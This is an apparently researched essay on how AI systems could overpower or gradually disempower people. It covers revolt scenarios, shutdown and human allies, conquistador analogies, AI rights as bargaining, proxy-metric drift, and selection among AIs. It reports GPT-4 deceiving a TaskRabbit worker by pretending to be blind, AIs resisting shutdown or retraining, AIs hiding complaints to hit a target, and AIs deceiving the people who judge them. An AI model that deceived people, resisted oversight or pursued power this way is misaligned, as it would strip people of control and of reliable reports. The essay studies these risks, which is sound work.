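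Combining the evidence is another fuzzy task, and it can produce very large errors. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and it passes five safety tests. A safe model would always pass, and a misaligned one has a 20% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to about 1 in 28,000. But if all five rest on the same mistaken assumption, so that a misaligned model that passes one passes them all, the chance is still about 1 in 46. A company that wrongly treated the tests as independent would underestimate the danger about 600-fold, even if every individual result were correct.

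Bowkis and colleagues expect such mistakes to be harder to find when AIs do the research. Many of the studies would come from copies of one model, so their errors would be correlated. In Chen's experiment, 98% of the methods that the agents proposed against flattery already used the same basic approach. AIs also make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might save an honesty test in a file whose name reveals to the model that it is being tested. And if developers reward AI research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers don't notice. All of this could happen without any AI deliberately sabotaging the research.

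Small risks in each generation would also add up. If every generation's safety assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance of ten in a row being right would be about 60%.

Human science has many of the same problems, and has usually corrected its errors in time through further experiments. Alignment researchers can do this too while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is another reason to prefer a slow takeoff. Later, they might discover an error only by releasing a dangerous model.

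This could affect whether safety or capability advances first. Suppose, for example, that a capability project and an alignment project would each take people ten months, and that work with measurable results takes up nine months of the first and five months of the second. If AIs do that work ten times as fast and people still do the rest, the capability project takes 1.9 months and the alignment project 5.5. The company then has a more capable model 3.6 months before it finishes the work on making the model safe. The proportions are invented, but Chen and colleagues have the same worry. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train, and faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days would take far longer to study.

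Poor judgement holds back capability research as well. *IdeaTaste* found AI proposals lacking mostly in areas that make AI more capable, so the difference between capability and alignment research may be smaller than in the example. AIs could also do the measurable parts of alignment research, leaving people more time for the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest such a division, in which people decide what to measure, AIs search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

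The gap in judgement should eventually close, because an AI that can do any remote job can by definition judge a research proposal as well as a skilled researcher. But if judgement is among the last skills AIs acquire, millions of AIs could be speeding up capability research before any of them can do the hardest parts of alignment research. A company could avoid this by holding back its next model until people had examined the safety evidence, but a rival that didn't wait might overtake it.

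## Whether outnumbering people means overpowering them

Even if many AIs acted together against people, having larger numbers would not guarantee that they won. Children outnumber soldiers in almost every country, but they can't overthrow the government. The Cold Takes essay notes that several hundred million AIs would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one, but an army also has weapons, bases and supplies.

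| Kind of strength | What a large AI population would have | What people would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | More running instances than there are people | The hardware that every instance runs on |
| Productive output | Most of the work that a computer can do | Most of the work that needs hands, until robots can do it |
| Property | None by law, though AIs might manage a lot of it | Legal ownership, and courts to enforce it |
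| Physical force | Any machines and weapons that people let AIs operate | Armies and police |
| Political standing | No votes or legal rights | Governments, and other people's loyalty |

A large population of capable AIs would almost automatically produce a lot, but it would have property, political standing and the means to use force only if people handed these over or the AIs found a way to take them.

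### Switching the AIs off

AIs run on servers that people own and can turn off. If people cut the power to 99% of the world's AI hardware, an AI population of 8.2 billion would fall to 82 million, far below the number of people.

Karnofsky accepts that this would make a revolt harder. But he expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, which would make switching them off expensive. If AIs did half of a country's work, a month without them would cost at least 4% of a year's output, and probably much more, because the people doing the other half would rely on them. A government could accept that loss once to stop a revolt it was sure about, but not every time somebody warned of one. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a RAND report by Michael Vermeer, who argues that countering a rogue AI might even require a global internet shutdown.

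People tend to depend more on AIs as the number of AIs grows, so shutting them down is least disruptive while there are few. Preparation could limit the disruption later. For example, a hospital that practised working without AI for one day a month would find it much easier to switch its AIs off in an emergency.

Karnofsky also thinks that a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown, for example with help from human allies. This is a guess about what capable opponents could do, and he calls his account speculative.

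### Bodies, property and resistance

An AI without a body can still get people to do things for it. Salib and Goldstein recount that when OpenAI was testing GPT-4, the model had to hire someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind. That was one small errand, but AIs that needed thousands of people to work against their own governments would have to deceive them or find willing supporters. Karnofsky expects they could do some of both.

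AIs might also be operating machines already. Karnofsky expects people to put AIs in charge of cars, robots and perhaps military drones because they would be useful there. How much physical force AIs had would then depend largely on which machines people had let them control. An army that let only people fire its weapons would leave AIs much weaker than one that automated its weapons, however many AIs there were.

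AIs would also need people to repair the servers, run the power stations and make new chips. If AIs defeated people before robots could do this work, the AIs' hardware would gradually fail. AIs planning a revolt would therefore have to wait for capable robots or leave enough people willing to keep working.

The law doesn't let an AI own anything, and its owner can take whatever it earns. Karnofsky replies that human allies could hold property for AIs. AIs that managed a company's money would also have some control over it, and could steal it as a dishonest accountant might. But victims of theft usually notice, and courts can freeze accounts, so property would be of little use to AIs in an open conflict unless they could also defend it.

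Armies, police and loyal AIs would resist a revolt, though Karnofsky argues that the AIs people turned to for help might be on the other side. If some AIs were reliably loyal, people could replace the rebel AIs with copies of the loyal ones, which no government has been able to do with human rebels. For example, if half the AIs ran on a rebellious model and half on a loyal one, the owners could double the number of loyal AIs by loading the loyal model onto the rebels' chips. To do this, they would have to know which model was loyal and still control the data centres.

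Karnofsky's conclusion may not depend on vast numbers of AIs. A company that acquired 100 million AI workers within a year would struggle to organise them, and many of their ideas would have to wait for factories, trials and regulators. But rivalry between the United States and China might lead both governments to give AIs military work early, and a thousand AIs running a country's air defences could do more harm than 100 million doing its bookkeeping. Karnofsky thinks a world with few AIs could be more dangerous in many ways, because a single AI that copied itself would have little competition for hardware. Large numbers still matter, mainly because they make people dependent on AIs and let AIs do a great deal of research and planning.

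### What the conquistadors' victories show

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. Two years later he had taken its capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at a meeting and gave orders through him for months. The Spanish later killed the emperor and ruled through puppets. One of these, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital, and his followers became less loyal.

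Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues from such cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that a small force can sometimes conquer large parts of the world if its technology, strategy and diplomacy are somewhat better than its opponents'. He suggests that an AI takeover might begin as a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers, and that by the end those advisers would be the real rulers.

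These conquests are also evidence against the argument from numbers. If a few hundred soldiers could control millions of people, a human minority might control an AI majority. People would already have weapons and a chain of command, and the AIs would have to organise a replacement while people watched them.

Cortés had far more than 500 men by the final assault, however. About 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies fought 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of their own side. Cortés had made the numbers roughly even by recruiting peoples who resented Aztec rule. AIs might find similar allies in a government that was losing a war, or in a political faction that wanted power. Such allies would have reason to worry about what the AIs would do afterward, because the Spanish broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

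The Spanish were not united either. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. A group of AIs might also succeed despite some rivalry within it, though the example doesn't show that AIs from rival companies would cooperate.

Several readers, including the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, objected that disease explains more than Kokotajlo allowed. One commenter cited an estimate that Old World diseases killed 90–95% of the native population of the Americas, and added that Europeans could not conquer African states, whose people had immunity to those diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had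 not changed.

His best reply to the disease objection is the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons. Neither plague nor civil war helped him. But his case looks less like a takeover than those of Cortés and Pizarro, because he had more support from home and took ports without conquering the empires behind them.

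All three commanders had an advantage that AIs would lack, since nobody in Mexico, Peru or India could switch them off. Still, the cases suggest that organisation and allies matter more than numbers. People who wanted to prevent an AI revolt would have at least as much reason to watch for AIs gaining human supporters as to limit the number of AIs.

### Whether AIs would do better to trade

A misaligned AI might not want a war even if it could fight one. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to produce paperclips. If it stole, people might deactivate it, and it could make no paperclips. If the law let it own property and trade, it could buy or manufacture paperclips openly and would have less reason to hide its aims. Barnett would give AIs some legal freedoms while keeping other controls on them.

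Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, develop the idea with game theory. They treat all AIs as one player and all people as another. Each side can attack or leave the other alone, and an attack by people includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
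| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. So both attack and get 1,000 each, instead of the 3,000 each they would get if neither attacked.

A legal right not to be shut down would not reliably prevent conflict between people and AIs. AIs would accept working for people only if they got more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and people would have to keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Meeting both conditions takes more than 4,000, which is possible if there is 5,000 to divide but not if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999. People also give something up by granting such a right, so AIs might expect them to withdraw it later.

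Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the war might leave no court to enforce it, but courts could enforce millions of ordinary bargains. In the model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained from a one-sided attack.

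The model ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is tiny. Suppose the two sides trade once a day, and there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading ends for good. They can expect about 1,000 trades, worth a total of 3,000 to each side, so a one-sided attack still pays better. Trade pays better only if the chance is below 0.06%. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months would have little reason to wait for the long-run gains.

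Even where trade has a higher payoff than attacking, it depends on both sides expecting peace. A side that expects an attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking first and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and think that granting AIs rights would help by showing that people intended to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had much in common, including a need for food and safety that AIs would not share. Trade doesn't always prevent war even between people. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

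Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection in the comments on Barnett's essay. He compared the proposal to preventing burglary by giving burglars the money. However much the law allows, he argued, an AI that wants more will look for ways to get it. For example, an AI that wanted to make paperclips and could own property might make even more of them by secretly causing a disaster that harmed people but not AIs. Barnett replied that people also want different things and mostly live in peace. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who attributes wars between rational opponents to failures of bargaining rather than to different values alone. Byrnes answered that nearly all people have a strong desire to fit in, which AIs might lack, and that a bargain to prevent an attack could amount to extortion.

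Barnett concedes that his argument would not work for an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but he expects such AIs to be rare. Byrnes thinks that many more AIs would have something to gain from harming people, and that a tiny fraction would be enough. A population of 100 million would include 100 such AIs even if they were only one in a million.

Bargaining also becomes harder when one side is growing stronger. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war between people and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so each prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. But if in a year the AIs would have a 95% chance of winning a war that destroys only 1%, they could then expect 94% from fighting, and people could keep at most about 6%. People who foresaw this would do better to fight immediately,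 unless the AIs could commit to not using their future strength, or unless peace would make the total about seven times larger. Salib and Goldstein believe the gains from trade avoid this problem. If the AI population grew several-fold a year, those gains would have to be very large and come quickly.

Trade also protects people only while they have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein point out that people could be worse than AIs at every task and still find work. They imagine a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, AIs that were short of chips might save their own computing time for more valuable work and pay people to look after servers.

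This fails if AIs are short of something people need to survive. A person's body uses about 100 watts of food energy. That much power would run about nine slow agents at the efficiency the fastest hardware reached in the AgentPerf test, and growing the food takes additional energy. Salib and Goldstein conclude that if energy were the scarcest resource, AIs would have a strong incentive to take it and let people starve. Even without such a shortage, AIs might hire people only at wages too low to live on.

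Their proposal also would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, the ability that the argument from numbers relies on most. With that right, the AI population could quickly become far larger than the human one, and copies that coordinated easily might no longer gain from peace. They also oppose giving AIs rights to self-improvement and comprehensive privacy.

### What copying does to votes and shared resources

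AIs that became citizens could outvote people without fighting them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if every digital mind had a vote, minds that multiplied quickly would soon form an enormous majority. They could then change tax and property laws. Elections might depend on who could afford to make the most copies.

Welfare payments have the same problem. Suppose a country of 100 million people pays everyone $10,000 a year, at a cost of $1 trillion. If 900 million digital minds gained an equal claim and the budget stayed the same, each recipient would get $1,000. That might be enough to run a digital mind for a year, but not to feed a person for that long.

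Shulman and Bostrom discuss minds whose interests matter morally, and they don't claim that every useful AI would have such interests. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises them for seeming to confuse two kinds of claim. A digital mind might have a stronger claim to a resource than a person because it would benefit more, or many ordinary digital minds might together have a stronger claim. Copying adds claims without strengthening any of them. This distinction matters for deciding what people owe an individual AI, but voting and equal payments give each individual the same share, so copying would overwhelm them in either case.

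One solution is to withhold the vote from AIs. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on this, but they note that foreign companies and immigrants can enforce contracts in American courts even though they cannot vote in federal elections. Governments rarely tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless, because a country that did so would lose the benefits of trading with them.

Shulman and Bostrom worry that excluding digital minds could repeat older forms of oppression, so they ask what rules people would accept for themselves. If people could duplicate themselves, they would probably have to share their votes with their duplicates. Someone who made 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. Parents who could produce a baby every few minutes might have to prove that they could support each one. If such rules would be fair to people, similar rules might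 be fair to AIs.

They suggest that digital minds could have 99.99% of resources and people 0.01%. This would be almost as good for the digital minds as having everything. It could also be very good for people, but only in a vastly larger economy. If world output grew a million-fold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times today's total. At today's output, the same share would be less than $2 a person each year.

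People would also need some assurance that the majority would not later take the remaining 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and will pass that aim on to their successors. Developers could do this only if they already knew how to give AIs the aims they intended.

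## Losing control without any revolt

People could lose control even if no AI wanted power and every AI did roughly what its user asked. A shop owner who tells an AI to raise sales may be happy with the result, and so may every other shop owner. But once AIs do most of the world's work, millions of such requests could together change society in ways that nobody chose and people can't reverse.

### Aiming at what people can measure

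Part one of *What failure looks like* depends on the difference between tasks that give quick results and tasks that don't. An AI trying to persuade a voter named Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't learn this way how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether it succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to make AIs extremely good at persuading Bob but much less good at helping him decide.

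From there, people lose control in stages:

1. Companies and governments give AIs targets they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, as substitutes for what they really want.
2. For a while the substitutes work, and people get richer.
3. AIs become so good at hitting the targets that they do it without delivering what the targets stood for. A police force, for example, gets fewer complaints by suppressing them.
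4. People notice, choose better targets and ban particular abuses.
5. The system becomes too complicated for people to correct, so they hand the correcting to AIs, which also need a measurable target.
6. Any large attempt to change course now has to overcome millions of AIs, each still pursuing its own target.

Christiano doubts that everyone would ever agree that things had gone wrong. Many people would sense it, but experts could reasonably argue that the AIs' targets were no worse than those of corrupt officials or company shareholders. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Clarke remarks in *Sam Clarke's Shortform* that this is not very different from a world in which powerful companies and states already pursue such targets, except that machines would pursue them.

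Users' ratings of chatbots are one such target, and they already diverge from what is good for users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't their own, or acting against their own values. In some, users asked for the exact words to send a romantic partner, sent them and later regretted it. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But users gave a thumbs-up to the moderate and severe cases more often than to the average conversation, so a developer that trained its model to earn thumbs-ups might get more of these harmful conversations.

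Such cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes only from conversations on which users sent feedback, and the people who send it may have changed. The study is good evidence that a popular measure can reward the wrong thing, but much weaker evidence about whether society could correct the mistake. The researchers found this one by looking for it.

In the comments under Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argued that the situation it describes would not last. Either people would have AIs aligned well enough to help them build better-aligned ones and undo the manipulation, or they would be unable to undo it and would soon lose almost everything. Christiano largely agreed that the period could be short, and thought AIs might take over by force perhaps a year after people lost the ability to steer. He had focused on the earlier period because it was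 the last time people could have acted.

### Companies that run without people

Christiano is concerned with what AIs aim at, while Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, is more concerned with competition between the companies that use them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that can do a manager's job. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, property and power begin to trade mainly with one another, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. The staff retire on generous terms and everyone enjoys cheap goods, which makes it hard to persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. In the end the companies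 use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate instead of being left behind, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so the strict countries give way. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who keep going if one of them wanders off, no matter who is in front. Likewise, fixing one company's AI would achieve little if a competitor took that company's place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align the AIs.

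The last step of the story is the weakest. Shareholders need to breathe, so a company whose AIs served them well would not use up the oxygen, or would at least warn them. Critch's companies use it up because their AIs' real aims are hard-to-interpret numbers that only roughly match what the owners wanted. The story therefore still depends on some misalignment, which owners might tolerate because of competition.

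Suppose a freight company earns $100 million a year and spends $95 million. A rival has AIs plan its routes and handle its bookings, and cuts its prices by 8%. If the company matches those prices with its existing staff, it will lose $3 million a year. So it replaces its planners and clerks with AIs, which cuts its costs to $85 million and makes it profitable again.

At first, managers approve every large contract and the board questions the AIs once a week. But the rival's AIs agree contracts in seconds, and customers won't wait a day for an answer. The company drops the approvals, then the weekly meetings. The managers have little left to do, and most leave. Three years later the AIs make 50,000 decisions a day, and the board sees a page of figures. Complaints have halved, partly because the AIs moved the complaints form to a page that few customers find. Everyone who would have noticed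 this has left, and the owners can no longer judge the company's decisions.

The owners could still reverse these decisions, but it would be expensive. Suppose that hiring and training 400 people would take a year and cost $40 million, and that competition has by now reduced the annual profit to $2 million. No bank will lend the money, because customers would leave during that year. The owners still have all their legal powers and can dismiss the AIs at the next board meeting, but only by replacing them with other AIs.

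*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test to humanity as a whole. People are permanently disempowered if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back, even if they are numerous and prosperous and still hold office. Getting it back takes skills as much as money. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies that stop hiring juniors also stop producing the experts who could judge an AI's work. If nobody has trained as a freight planner for fifteen years, the company can't rehire 400 of them at any price.

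Competition might force companies to replace people with AI, even if their owners foresee that keeping people and using AI to help them would work better in the long run. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) simulates both approaches. Replacing one's own effort with AI paid off sooner, but a population that began with people using AI as an aid overtook one that began with people using it as a replacement after 18 generations. When the two approaches competed within one population, however, replacement spread even though using AI as an aid was better in the long run.

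### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing. If AIs can do the work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens too.

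In the economy, wages fall as AIs take over jobs, so people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what they want. People also stop making the decisions inside companies. In the state, taxes come increasingly from AI companies, and AIs staff the offices and the police. The government can then ignore its citizens with few consequences and has less reason to fear a revolt. In culture, AIs produce more of what people read and watch. Until now, an idea that ruined everyone who held it had trouble spreading because it needed people to pass it on, but AIs could keep spreading it.

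Each change makes the others worse. A company that makes its money from AI can pay for lobbying, the new laws help it automate further, and friendly AI companions make all this feel normal. No official has to want this outcome, because officials can contribute to it just by doing their jobs, as when a finance minister taxes the most profitable industry or a police chief buys the most effective software.

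*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that this argument relies on how well institutions serve people today. If they already serve people badly, the elections, courts and markets that are supposed to correct the drift may be less useful than Kulveit and colleagues hope. The objection applies more to their remedies than to their warning. It also shows why measurement matters, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking figures such as AI's share of national income.

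### Selection among AIs and companies

Competition can also change what AIs are like. AIs or companies that gain resources and make copies faster than others become more common, whatever their makers intended. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to argue that this competition will favour AIs that preserve themselves and replace people.

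| Condition | How AI models meet it | How they differ from animals |
|---|---|---|
| Variation: individuals differ | Companies train models differently, and customers adapt them | A market with four models offers little variety |
| Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents | Copies have the same weights, and developers use each generation to help build the next | A new model may be a large redesign, and developers borrow ideas from rivals |
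| Differing success: some types multiply faster | Owners run more copies of the models that earn the most | People decide which models to copy, and can choose obedient ones |

AI models therefore meet all three conditions, at least loosely. Companies do too, since they differ, keep their habits for years, and grow or go bankrupt. Inheritance may work faster in AIs than in animals, because an AI can pass on what it has learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this process.

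But meeting the conditions doesn't settle what selection will favour. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Breeders also choose which animals reproduce, and they got docile dogs because they selected for docility. Customers, similarly, don't want an AI that resists being switched off. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that highly capable AIs reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a Quillette article by one of them, treats natural selection as a proven way to produce selfish creatures, in computers as well as in nature.

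The comparison with dogs holds only while people choose which AIs to use. In the freight company, the AIs would soon decide which model to use for route planning, and they would choose whichever moved the most freight. People would then no longer be selecting for docility, even though nobody had released an AI into the wild.

People can also select for the wrong thing. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each successor gets. In this model, if an AI can gain computing power both by being useful and by deceiving the people who judge it, the AIs that eventually dominate do both. For example, if usefulness and deception can each add up to 10 points to an AI's score, a perfectly useful and honest AI scores 10 and loses to an equally useful one that scores 20 by also deceiving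 its judges. Harris suggests basing the decision on objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, but a test rewards only what it measures, which brings back the problem Christiano describes.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when selection would favour AIs that help people. Helping uses resources that an AI could have used to copy itself, and if it makes everyone richer, the AIs that don't help benefit too. Lo and Zhao find that selection can still favour helping, because copies of one model tend to fail together and people can choose which ones to restart.

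Suppose that each copy of a model either helps people or only makes more copies. In a normal year the helpers double in number and the copiers triple. In one year out of five a shared fault stops every copy, and people restart only the helpers. A model whose copies all refuse to help grows fastest until the first fault, then dies out. A model whose copies all help grows 256-fold in ten years with two faults. Growth over the same period is highest, at 396-fold, when 60% of the copies help. Selection therefore favours models in which most copies help but some do not.

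This protection disappears if AIs can recover on their own. With the same numbers, once about 43% of the copiers can restart after a fault without people, a model with no helpers grows fastest. A large AI population also weakens the protection. If people can restart a million copies and there are a billion, pleasing people makes little difference to a copy's chances. People might also stop checking which AIs deserve a restart, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit whether or not they check.

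Lo and Zhao add that selection might favour some helpfulness, but not enough for people to survive. If AIs can't recover from a failure without people at all, however, a shrinking human population weakens the AIs too, and in the model they never drive people to extinction. Heavy penalties are an unreliable substitute for this dependence, since they too can favour AIs that only look obedient. The model drastically simplifies both people and AIs, but it identifies AIs' need for human help after a failure as something people could try to preserve.

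### A smooth takeoff that still ends badly

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* takes selection much further. It is a forum essay aimed at people who expect society to muddle through a slow takeoff, and it grants them most of what they hope for:

- Superintelligent AIs have a fair chance of being somewhat kind.
- Experiments on AIs near human level show reasonably well how slightly superhuman AIs will behave.
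- People keep improving their control over superhuman AIs.
- They use those AIs to build defences that detect and stop any AI that tries to grow explosively.
- The new AI economy treats the Earth as a protected zone and has something like property rights.

The essay also assumes that governments can't agree to halt AI or manage its development together, and that nobody fully solves alignment before groups of partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system.

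Even then, the essay predicts that most biological humans will die or die out within 10 to 80 years, and calls 80 very unrealistic. At least one family of digital minds will be "grabby", meaning that it tries to acquire as much as it can. While the solar system has unused resources, the others can be generous. When the resources run out, the grabbiest will have the most, and no single authority will exist to stop them. The first AIs might be kind, but their descendants would also have to stay kind through what could be thousands of years of change at AI speed. While playing Factorio, a game about building factories on an alien planet, the author tried hard not to harm the inhabitants but was still very tempted to destroy a settlement on the only convenient oil field.

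How long this would take depends on how much of their profit the kinder companies spend on people. Suppose that one AI company in a hundred reinvests all of its profit and the rest spend a fifth of theirs on people. The table shows when the companies that reinvest all their profit would own half of everything.

| Annual return on investment | Others spend 20% of profit on people | Others spend 1% of profit on people |
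|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 250 years | About 5,000 years |
| 100% | 44 years | About 920 years |

If growth is rapid and companies are generous, the result falls within the essay's range. But people could live very well on 1% of a much larger economy, and selection would then take centuries even at returns of 100% a year. The essay's timetable therefore requires something faster than differences in saving, such as theft, war or a race to claim the rest of the solar system. The essay suggests that defences might hold at first but would eventually lose to whoever had taken the most stars.

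One commenter pointed out that people who could perfectly defend a region of space would lose the rest of the universe but not their lives. Another compared planning for all this to seeing an early steam engine in 1712 and trying to plan for radio, nuclear weapons and the internet. A third thought the danger didn't require grabby AIs, since a few people in charge of obedient AIs could treat everyone else just as badly. The author admits to being very uncertain and says that some form of muddling through might produce lasting safeguards. The essay is about superintelligence, so it bears on human-level AI mainly as a warning that an arrangement that works in the first decade may not last.

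### Owners, taxes and the record of past automation

An owner with an aligned AI could tell it to look after the owner's interests. The AI in the freight company would then report the hidden complaints form without being asked, and warn the board before the board dismissed the last people who understood the business. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AIs could even be very good, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Its rough guess is that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, partly because people could deal with the problems as they appeared.

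This objection doesn't depend on people doing the work, so it can still hold when they are a small minority of workers. But it applies only to people who own something, and only while courts and police uphold their ownership. It is also weaker when companies compete. Every freight company's AI might warn its owners that they were all giving up too much control, yet each owner might be unable to stop alone. Aligned AIs could help the owners negotiate a common limit, if competition law allowed it and companies abroad joined in. Dealing with problems as they appear also requires people who can recognise them, and the freight company lost those people first.

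Governments could share the gains through taxes. If a country's output grew tenfold and AIs produced nine-tenths of it, a 10% tax on the AIs' output would raise 90% of what the whole country used to produce. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes placing AIs inside a special kind of corporation, points out that the returns from automation will have to go somewhere. People could receive an income as shareholders or citizens without jobs.

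The difficulty is making sure that governments keep paying. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution makes people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to countries that live on oil, and argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to. Norway's experience supports acting early, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The paper exaggerates in saying that most citizens of oil-dependent countries, among which it counts Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in how they are ruled. A tax could therefore keep people comfortable when few of them work, but it wouldn't by itself keep them in control.

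Past automation did not end human control. Looms and tractors replaced a great deal of human work, but people found other jobs, including running the machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could compete with people for the new jobs as well as the old ones. The history of automation is therefore reassuring only about the period in which AI can do some jobs but not others. The only past societies whose citizens did just a small part of the work relied on slave labour or oil.

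Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for describing a society that slides towards disaster while hardly anyone fights back and every reaction makes things worse. History contains many examples of resistance, and Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the rioters who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička expects serious conflict, perhaps between people who live off the AI industry and people who lose by it, and thinks that fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI itself does.

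This makes a smooth, worldwide loss of control less likely, though the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived. The criticism also doesn't apply to Christiano or Critch, who both describe popular opposition and explain why it fails. People who want to bargain over AI have the most leverage while employers still need them. A general strike stops the whole economy if people do all the work, but only about 5% of it, plus whatever relies on those jobs, if AIs do the other 95%. An employer might then respond by automating the remaining jobs too.

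Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. If one large country kept people in charge and remained prosperous, others could copy it. Christiano and Critch expect such a country to fall behind and give way. The outcome would depend on how much output the country lost by keeping people involved in its decisions, and whether its neighbours used their advantage to threaten it.
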